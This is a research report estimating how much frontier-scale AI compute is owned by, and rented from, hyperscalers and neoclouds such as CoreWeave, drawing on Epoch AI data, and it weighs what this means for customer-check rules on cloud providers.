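# How Much Frontier-Scale AI Training Compute Can Be Rented from Cloud Providers

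## Background: what it means for frontier compute to be rentable

Companies that train the most capable AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips. Some rent them from cloud companies, which sell the use of computing equipment they own, while others use a parent company's chips or buy their own. The difference matters for AI governance because some proposals would have cloud companies watch for very large training runs. Such a rule would cover only developers that rent from a cloud company, not a lab that trains in its own data centre.

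Under a rule requiring customer checks, a compute provider would establish who its customers are, notice when one of them uses enough computing power for a very large training run, and report the run to a government or refuse to host it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The coverage of such a rule is the share of frontier developers' compute that they hold through a company the rule would bind.

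"Frontier developer" here means a company that trains the most capable models. The main estimates of how much compute these companies use come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the five that Epoch AI believes had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. All five are American. The leading Chinese labs also have models strong enough to qualify, but the estimates leave them out, so coverage figures based on these estimates apply only to American frontier developers.

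### Chips, units and training runs

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculation. Most of that calculation is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers (Peake, *AI Chip Architectures*). Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators called GPUs, Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. These chips differ a good deal in speed, so the number of chips a company has is a poor guide to how much computing power it has.

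The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset on who holds the world's accelerators, uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers the chip handles. For chips that cannot work in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times that, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so each one counts as about two-thirds of an H100e.

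H100e is based on peak speed, but chips rarely run at their peak, and for some work other properties matter as much as arithmetic. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips for inference (running a finished model for its users) on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. The choice of measure makes a large difference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agentic inference, where models work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For questions about renting, the more serious weakness is that H100e can be added up across sites, however far apart they are. Ten sites with 10,000 H100e each have the same total as one site with 100,000, but a developer planning a very large training run would not consider them equivalent.

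H100e measures how fast a set of chips can work, while training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. A single H100 at peak speed would need about 8,000 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. A developer that gets a third of the peak speed out of its chips and wants to finish in 100 days would need about 88,000 H100s.

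Those chips have to work as one machine. The developer splits the model and its training data among them, and at every step they have to exchange results before any of them can continue. One slow connection can leave the other chips idle, so developers train on large clusters with fast links between the chips. These clusters have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records that Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s, and used 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it announced in 2025 but never released. xAI opened its Colossus site near Memphis in September 2024 with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation. A cluster large enough for a frontier training run in early 2024 is probably too small for one now.

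The same arithmetic would make customer checks workable. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. If it rents out 20,000 H100s for 90 days, it can multiply chips by seconds by peak speed and conclude that the customer performed at most about 3×10²⁶ operations, without looking at any code or data. It cannot tell from this figure whether the customer did one large training run, many small ones, or inference.

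That last ambiguity affects nearly all the evidence on frontier compute, because labs use their chips for much more than training the models they release. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Experiments take up much of the research and development share, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* presents new evidence from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that the final training run takes up less than half of it. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time. An estimate that a lab rents nearly all its compute is therefore good evidence that it trains on rented chips, but does not show where it trained any one model. Establishing that requires records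 of individual data centres and models.

### How a lab can hold compute

Two kinds of company rent out most of the compute. Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centres, which in this report means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All but Meta had a cloud business, according to Epoch AI's documentation from early 2026. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Epoch AI names CoreWeave as the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, followed by Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and at least dozens of others. People in the industry usually speak of buying and selling cloud capacity, but this report calls it renting because the customer owns neither the chips nor the building.

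The most familiar arrangement is short-term rental, in which a customer uses chips for hours or months and then returns them. Clear examples of frontier models trained this way are hard to find. The closest may be Grok 2, which xAI trained in 2024 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. But Epoch AI sees a good chance that xAI was still using the cluster in 2026, because multi-year contracts are common for large AI deals.

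Most of what frontier labs rent looks more like dedicated capacity, meaning chips, often a whole site of them, that a cloud company owns but reserves for one customer under a long contract. For example, Anthropic is the sole or main user of the roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, or about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, calls five-year contracts typical. Under such a deal, Anthropic is still Amazon's customer and Amazon could check it like any other, but nobody else can rent those chips while the contract lasts.

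A lab that uses its parent company's compute has no outside supplier. Google DeepMind uses chips that Google owns, and Google decides how large a share it gets. Google is also one of the largest cloud companies, which makes rules for cloud companies harder to draft. A rule covering every large training run in a cloud company's data centres would include DeepMind, but a rule covering only cloud companies' dealings with customers would not, because DeepMind is part of Google. Neither rule would cover Meta's lab when it trains on Meta's own chips, as long as Meta does not count as a cloud company.

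Under a direct lease, a newer arrangement, a lab leases the chips themselves and has them hosted in a facility run for it, rather than buying a cloud service. Anthropic disclosed such a programme, Anthropic Direct, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. The owner of leased chips need not be a technology company. In one financing that Epoch AI describes, a special-purpose vehicle owns the TPUs, and Anthropic's lease payments service the vehicle's debt. It is unclear whether the "provider" in such a case would be the owner, which may employ no engineers, or the company that runs the building.

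Outright ownership is rare among labs that are not part of a larger technology company. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major one that owned most of the compute it used, and even then outside investors part-owned some of its data centres. A data centre can also move from one category to another. xAI owned its first site, Colossus 1, when it opened in 2024. The acquisition made the site parent-owned compute, and it became dedicated capacity in May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. The chips stayed in the same place and most of the hardware stayed the same, but SpaceX was now a provider with a customer to check.

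### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The question "How much frontier compute can be rented?" has at least four answers, because it can refer to four different sets of chips. Each set in the table is usually smaller than the one above it, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Quantity | Evidence that measures it |
|---|---|
| Chips owned by companies that run clouds | Estimates from chip sales, divided among owners |
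| Chips those companies rent to outsiders | Cloud companies' accounts and statements to investors |
| Rented chips that frontier developers use | Estimates of each lab's compute, checked against contracts, filings and records of data centres |
| Chips a newcomer could rent today in one cluster large enough for a frontier run | Rental prices and reports of what is available |

Ownership is the easiest of these quantities to estimate, but the estimates are easy to misread. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is not exactly the share owned by cloud providers, since it includes Meta and leaves out the neoclouds. It also doesn't show who was using the chips, because Epoch AI assigns compute rented by a lab to the cloud company. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), many of the largest systems are available remotely,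 so their location may not reveal who uses them either.

Cloud companies keep a large part of their computing capacity for their own use. Hyperscalers use their chips for their own AI labs and products, such as the systems that choose which advertisements people see. Google has put its cloud division's share of its machine-learning compute at around half for 2025. The division does not rent out all of that half, because it also runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Adding up the companies' figures also risks double counting, because Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers.

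Frontier developers are only some of those customers. The world's stock of AI compute had reached about 20 million H100e by May 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues from tentative estimates that others used most of it. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a lab's rented compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres. The lab usually earns money from this, but it may be unable to move those chips to research or training. Epoch AI estimates that whether these chips are counted may change its figures for the two labs by around 10 to 25%.

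The order of the table can fail to hold here. SpaceX began renting out part of Colossus only in 2026, so an estimate of the first two quantities based on a list of established cloud companies will omit those chips, even though they are among the chips that Anthropic uses. Direct leases cause the opposite problem, since a lab may depend on chips that it neither owns nor rents from a cloud company.

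A newcomer today could rent much less compute than frontier developers do, because the chips have to be free and enough of them have to sit in one cluster with fast connections. A provider with 50,000 idle H100s spread over a dozen sites could serve hundreds of ordinary customers but couldn't take on the 88,000-chip run worked out above. Long contracts further limit what a newcomer could rent. The Indiana campus adds 470,000 H100e to the compute that frontier developers rent, but none of it is available to a new customer. A newcomer with enough money could order its own site from a cloud company, but would have to wait for it to be built.

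So frontier labs can rent most of their compute from cloud companies even when almost none of it is available on the open market. For customer checks meant to catch existing labs, the relevant figure is how much compute those labs rent. The amount on the open market matters for catching an unknown developer who might rent a frontier-scale cluster at short notice.

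## Estimates from chip sales: who owns the accelerators

Large technology companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they own, so the best public estimates are based on chip makers' sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents such estimates for the end of 2025. They imply that the four hyperscalers with a cloud business (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle) held about 60% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then.

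Epoch AI estimates who owns the accelerators by working out how many chips each maker has sold and then dividing them among the buyers. For Nvidia's chips, the second step is harder, because Nvidia sells most of the world's AI compute and there are hundreds of billions of dollars of sales to allocate. Google's and Amazon's chips are easier to allocate because, until 2026, each company kept almost all of the chips it designed.

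### Counting the chips sold

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's quarterly revenue. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's data-centre division took in $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from computing products and the rest from networking equipment. Epoch AI excludes the networking revenue and subtracts another 1 to 5% for software and cloud services. It then uses Nvidia's remarks to investors to split the remainder among chip models, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For 2024 it prices the H100 and the similar H200, which together make up most of Nvidia's Hopper generation, at $25,000 to $32,000. It prices the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, at $33,000 to $42,000.

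Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so using Huang's numbers instead would add roughly 850,000 H100e to the world total, or about 4%. An error of that size hardly matters when estimating who owns the chips.

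Chips that a company designs for itself are harder to count, because nobody reports revenue from selling them. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based partly on satellite data on two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic and partly on guesses about those campuses' share of the total. A month later, Amazon told investors that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure. The difference of 1.1 million chips is about 700,000 H100e, more than xAI owned at the time.

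For AMD, Epoch AI again divides revenue by price, and for Huawei it combines analysts' estimates of shipments. It leaves out chips from Intel, start-ups such as Cerebras, and Meta's and Microsoft's in-house programmes. Epoch AI thinks the makers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta, for example, has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

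Published world totals differ mainly because they cover different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million H100e. The last quarter of 2025 then added about 4.5 million, based on figures in Voronoi's graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The graphic attributes 65.5% of that quarter's computing power to Nvidia and 976,000 H100e to Google.

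### Dividing Nvidia's sales among buyers

Nvidia's list of direct customers doesn't reliably show who ends up with its chips, because many go first to companies that build servers. Around 20% of its revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, and much of that presumably came from Foxconn, a contract manufacturer. But Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest end customers. Epoch AI has collected these disclosures and inferred which companies they cover.

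| Quarter ending | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Buyers probably included |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | roughly 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | about 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| April 2025 | just under 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| July 2025 | about 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2026 | slightly over 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta |

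The percentages barely change after January 2025, but the last row includes Meta and the others do not. If the four cloud companies accounted for half of the revenue in mid-2025, the five hyperscalers accounted for about 60%, so their combined share fell by the end of the year. Consistent with this, Nvidia told investors that its other customers had led the growth that quarter.

Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide this total among individual companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data-centre products, and Microsoft presumably bought few gaming chips, so its share of data-centre revenue was about 21%. The same method gives Meta 11% and Amazon and Google 8% each for 2024.

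Epoch AI had no new analyst figures for 2025, so it adjusted the old ones to fit Nvidia's remarks and each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, even though AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI considered this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It kept Microsoft's at 21% and raised Amazon's and Google's to about 9% each.

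The estimate for Oracle is the least certain of the five, because few analysts have covered its chip purchases. Oracle spent about $35 billion on capital projects in the four quarters to November 2025, around half of Meta's total for the year. But it leases its buildings, and has said that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Oracle accounted for 7 to 8% of Nvidia's AI chip sales in 2025, rather than the 6% implied by a simple comparison of spending. That would mean Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of the year. Its largest site, the campus in Abilene, Texas, that it runs for OpenAI, had about 250,000 H100e installed by September. It seems plausible that about half of Oracle's purchases went to its largest customer, since it also rents AI chips to others, including ByteDance.

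A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the biggest buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the average price across all buyers is the full price times (1 − *h* × *d*), while a hyperscaler pays the full price times (1 − *d*). Its chips per dollar, relative to the average, are therefore:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5 to 10%. With hyperscalers at half of the market, the formula gives a factor of 1.03 to 1.06, and Epoch AI multiplies the hyperscalers' chip counts by it.

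The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI assigns a range to each uncertain input, such as Meta's share of sales or the price of a B200, then repeatedly draws a value from each range and recalculates the holdings. It publishes the median, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the interval. Epoch AI warns against reading too much into overlapping intervals. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than estimated, every buyer's holdings shrink together, so two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which company owns more.

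Epoch AI uses other data for two buyers: the operating capacity of xAI's Memphis data centres, and the electrical power that CoreWeave discloses every quarter. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI estimates from the power draw of each chip generation that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and owned about 852,000, including chips waiting for a powered building. As a check, it multiplied the running chips by typical rental prices and got $4.93 billion for 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

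### Google as a worked example

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and roughly 65% of it, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Analysts attribute around 90% of that to Google, so Google spent about $12 billion.

Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU from what it costs to make. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000, including the processor, memory, packaging and testing. Broadcom probably keeps around 60% of the sale price as gross profit, so Google pays the cost divided by 0.4, or about $12,000. Older models are cheaper, at about $4,100 for a v6e. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 2 million TPUs were delivered in 2025, which is consistent with $12 billion at an average of $6,000 each. Converting every model to H100e gives almost 4 million by the end of 2025, with an interval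 of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

Google also buys Nvidia GPUs, partly to rent to cloud customers who prefer them and partly, according to one industry analyst, because it cannot get enough TPUs. If Nvidia's share of all chips sold since 2022 was similar to its 65.5% in the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100e. Google's 9%, with a little added for the discount, would be about 1.2 million.

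The published split is close to this. Morris's Financial Times report on the estimates, *Google controls ~25% of global AI compute*, gave 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs. These add up to about the 5 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Google, so they are evidently H100-equivalents, not chip counts. About three-quarters of the Google total therefore depends on estimates of Broadcom's revenue and profit margin, and there is no disclosure comparable to Huang's or Amazon's to check them against.

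### Holdings at the end of 2025

The table combines Epoch AI's own figures with company totals from the explorer, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The last two holdings before the total are calculated. The figure for Chinese companies adds their official Nvidia purchases to Huawei's output, and "everyone else" is the remainder.

| Owner | Holding (H100e) | Share of world total |
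|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese companies | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3.2 million | 16% |
| World | about 20 million | 100% |

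The five hyperscalers hold about 14.3 million H100e, or 71% of the total, which matches the share that Epoch AI publishes. Network World wrongly describes Amazon's GPUs as AMD's. Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon and attributes most of Amazon's compute to Nvidia.

Without Meta, the share falls to 60%. This is a better starting point for a rule aimed at cloud companies, but it leaves out the neoclouds. Adding CoreWeave brings the figure to about 64%. Epoch AI thinks other neoclouds may own a majority of the Nvidia compute it cannot attribute to any owner. If they held half of the "everyone else" row, companies that rent out accelerators would own about 72% of the world's AI compute. That is almost the same as the five hyperscalers' share, but it covers a different group of companies. Each of these shares is an upper limit on what could be rented, because the hyperscalers keep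 many of their chips for themselves.

Epoch AI has published more than one figure for the five companies' combined share. Its chart gives 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, while its newsletter gives about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The lower figures are probably older. Network World reported "more than 60%" on 10 April 2026, four days after the explorer's launch, but the launch announcement now gives "over 70%". Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, quoted 71% from what it called the April 2026 dataset.

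Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference in either place, but a revision soon after launch would account for it. A small revision would be enough, because 14.3 million H100e is 71% of a world total of 20 million and two-thirds of a total of 21.5 million. The current figure is 71%. Both versions show the share rising by 7 or 8 percentage points over seven quarters.

### The change from 2023 to 2026

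Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023, $47.5 billion the year after and $115.3 billion the year after that. In the single quarter from August to October 2026, it was $107.6 billion. The stock of chips has grown just as steeply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so owners outside the big five held nearly as much at the end of that year (about 5.8 million H100e) as the whole world had held a year earlier, even though their share was shrinking.

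Evidence on who owned the chips is limited for 2023. Epoch AI tracks Google's TPUs only from that year onward, and it starts its five-company series in 2024 because totals based on less than a year of past data are unstable. For 2023, it extends analysts' later estimates back with wider uncertainty. In an earlier analysis, from 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 3 million H100s since the start of 2022, but it could only place the largest buyer's share between 12% and 25%.

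The most widely quoted count from that period came from Omdia, a market research firm. In late 2024 it estimated that Microsoft had bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, against 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Because this count leaves out TPUs, Microsoft looks like the dominant owner and Google comes fourth. Omdia's totals also look low. Meta had said in January 2024 that it planned to buy about 340,000 Hopper chips that year, although it never confirmed doing so. Epoch AI uses the proportions between the five companies but not the counts, since Omdia's figure for Nvidia's total sales is well below Epoch's own and may cover only part of the year.

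The five-company series stops at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI had not finalised its data for the first quarter of 2026 when it calculated the share. Nvidia's accounts give some idea of what has happened since. Of the $107.6 billion for the quarter Nvidia announced in November 2026, $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from a category for AI clouds, industry and enterprises, and equals everything Nvidia's data-centre division earned in the year to January 2024. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's analysis, puts the non-hyperscale share at 44.1%, slightly below the previous quarter's peak of 45.3%.

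Nvidia must be counting more companies as hyperscale than it did before, so the hyperscalers' 56% share in October can't be compared with the figure of just over 50% for January 2026 in the earlier table. According to the filing, non-hyperscale revenue had grown 195% in a year and the whole division's revenue 110%, so the non-hyperscale share must have been about 31% in late 2025 and the hyperscalers' share about 69%. Only one quarter later, Nvidia gave the hyperscalers' share as slightly over 50%. Within the new categories, their share fell from about 69% to 56% in a year, as neoclouds and other buyers expanded faster.

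The effect on ownership is probably modest, because the hyperscalers also have their own chips. If each chip maker's share of new computing power stayed as it was in late 2025, and the five companies bought 56% of Nvidia's output and most of AMD's, they would get about two-thirds of the new supply, including Google's and Amazon's own chips. This is slightly less than the 71% they already held, so their share has probably stopped rising.

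Google's part of that calculation is also becoming less certain. Through 2025, Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google. Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom, with about a gigawatt due in 2026. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20% of the year's TPU production. Who counts as the owner of those chips depends on how the deals are financed.

### Chips sold but not yet running

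The 20 million figure covers chips sold, some of which were not yet working at the end of 2025. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The server then has to be built, shipped, installed and connected to power. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was putting some new systems into use within weeks of getting access to a building.

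Because sales are growing fast, even a short delay between a chip's sale and its operation makes a large difference. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the typical delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. A one-quarter delay reduces Google's 5 million to about 4 million. These lower figures are better for comparing labs' compute with the world total, since labs can only use chips that are running.

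The delay also makes the rows of the ownership table less comparable. The hyperscalers' holdings include chips still on their way to a data centre, while xAI's figure mostly covers chips already in operation, so xAI probably held more than 550,000 H100e.

### Chinese companies and smuggled chips

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling. They had bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia through official channels since 2022, and about 700,000 from Huawei in 2024 and 2025. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of computing power after the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

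China's figure leaves out chips smuggled into the country in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, and the explorer shows them only if the user switches on a separate category. The world total already includes them because Nvidia sold them. Epoch AI assumes that none came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they are counted in the "everyone else" row. Moving them to the Chinese row would raise China's share to between 7% and 14%.

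Some of the suspected smuggling routes run through cloud companies. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. If the allegation is true, a rule that relied on Megaspeed to check its customers would have missed those chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without smuggling any, and Epoch AI counts those chips as the cloud company's.

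### The owners nobody has listed

The "everyone else" row covers about 3.2 million H100e, more than Amazon owns, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Neoclouds are probably the largest group. Another group is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support to build national computing capacity. Sovereign AI projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies own most of the projects, and many of those companies are neoclouds, so the two groups overlap and can't be added together.

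Some of the rest belongs to organisations that buy chips for their own work. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, mostly for self-driving cars. American national laboratories run large clusters for scientific simulation. Each known holding in this row is far smaller than those of the hyperscalers, but a cluster of 88,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, would be less than 3% of the row's total.

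Epoch AI treats the company that seems to control the chips as their owner, without applying a legal test. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2, but all of its chips count as xAI's. At Abilene, Oracle buys the computing equipment, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the chips. Epoch AI lists these chips under Oracle, which has OpenAI as a customer. A customer-check rule that applied to the owner of the building would bind Crusoe and Blue Owl rather than Oracle.

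## Cloud companies' accounts: how much they rent to outsiders

Cloud companies' reports to investors are the obvious place to look for how much of their accelerator capacity they rent out and how much they keep for themselves. Every quarter they report revenue, capital spending and usually a backlog, which is the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received. The hyperscalers do not disclose how much of their capital spending goes on AI, so outsiders cannot work out the split from spending alone, though Google has given a rough one. The neocloud CoreWeave's accounts are easier to interpret, because it does little except rent out accelerators and it publishes the electrical power its data centres run on.

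### Google Cloud

Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. Epoch AI estimates that Google was running 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the division would have had about 2 million.

Outside customers rented fewer chips than that, because the division uses some of its chips to run Gemini for businesses. These businesses reach Gemini through a subscription or through Vertex, Google's platform for developers. They do not control the chips and could not train anything on them.

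Suppose that *g* is the share of all Google's machine-learning compute that runs Gemini inside the Cloud division, and *r* is the share outside the division that goes to work unrelated to frontier AI, such as recommending videos. Then:

Compute rented to outsiders = 50% − *g*

Compute for DeepMind and its models = 50% − *r* + *g*

DeepMind's share is more than half only if *g* is larger than *r*. Epoch AI guesses that *g* is smaller than *r*, which would put DeepMind slightly under half, but *g* could still have a range of values. Outsiders would rent 1.6 million H100e if Gemini took 10% of Google's total, and 1 million if it took 25%. Even 1 million is more than CoreWeave was running for all its customers at the time.

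The division's revenue has since grown to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and its operating income tripled to $11.12 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent a record $51.4 billion on capital projects in the same quarter, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Xinhua attributes the growth to enterprise AI "infrastructure and solutions", which seems to cover both rented chips and Gemini, so it is unclear whether outsiders now get a larger share of the division's compute.

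The Chinese news report *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) puts Google Cloud's order backlog at 3.7 trillion in its headline, without naming a currency. The figure is almost certainly in yuan, since $3.7 trillion would be 30 years of revenue at the current rate. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the backlog is a little over $500 billion, or roughly four years of revenue.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle

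There is no comparable split for Microsoft or Amazon. Epoch AI knows little about the scale of either company's own frontier AI work and thinks it could be large, given their size. Capital spending is a poor guide to the split. Amazon spends more than any other hyperscaler, but a large minority of that goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Microsoft spent about $110 billion in 2025, which covered both the chips it uses itself and those it rents out.

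Another approach is to add up what known customers rent, which gives a minimum. The 470,000 H100e at Anthropic's Indiana campus were 19% of the AI computing capacity Amazon owned at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rents chips from Amazon elsewhere, so Amazon must have been renting at least a fifth of its capacity to Anthropic. Amazon's other cloud customers would add to that share.

The chip use of OpenAI, Microsoft's largest AI customer, is harder to isolate. OpenAI rents some of Microsoft's chips for its own use, while Microsoft uses others to sell OpenAI's models to businesses through Azure, its cloud service. Epoch AI suggests that counting this second group would add about 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's total of 1.7 million H100e. An extra 25% would be about 425,000 H100e, or 12% of what Microsoft owned.

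Oracle is a simpler case, since it has no frontier lab of its own and presumably rents out nearly all of its million or so H100e. It was a late arrival, with capital spending that Epoch AI puts at about $7 billion in 2023, $11 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. SemiAnalysis found that Oracle leased over 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company. Some of that capacity was for ordinary cloud computing, and Oracle has told investors that AI does not account for all of its cloud growth.

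Oracle's customer base has become more concentrated over the same period. The 20,000 H100s it rented to xAI counted as a large cluster in 2024. By September 2025, OpenAI's campus at Abilene held the equivalent of about a quarter of the accelerators Oracle owned at the end of the year, and it was still growing. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which tracks large clusters and their owners, gives a target of 450,000 GPUs for Abilene, most more powerful than an H100.

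### CoreWeave

CoreWeave launched its cloud platform in 2020. Its revenue was only $16 million in 2022, when the AI boom began, according to Fortune (2025). It rose to $229 million in 2023, $1.9 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. Revenue was $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company expects at least $13 billion for the year.

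The table shows the capacity behind those figures. It combines data from Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an article in The Energy Mag on the June 2026 results, and Global Data Center Hub's analysis of the latest quarter, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

| End of | Power in operation | Power under contract | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
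| September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW | $55.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | about 3.7 GW | about $104 billion |
| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW | about $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave had about 920 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025. At that rate, 1.7 gigawatts would support a little under 1.6 million H100e, about twice as many as nine months earlier. The true figure is probably higher, because newer chips do more work for the same power. More than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain, but it isn't clear how much of that is running.

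Very little of this capacity is open to a new customer. CoreWeave sells most of it under committed contracts with initial terms of one to six years, and the rest on demand, by the hour. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, a set of notes on the company's reports to regulators, lists committed contracts as 88% of revenue in 2023, 96% in 2024 and 98% in 2025. On-demand customers therefore paid about $100 million in 2025. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent fewer than 6,000 chips for a year.

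This may have loosened slightly in 2026. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave's managers credited part of the latest quarter's profit to short-term contracts but did not say what share of revenue those contracts made up. It also reports that the company has arranged a $2.6 billion loan designed for shorter contracts. However, short-term contracts do not necessarily provide compute on demand.

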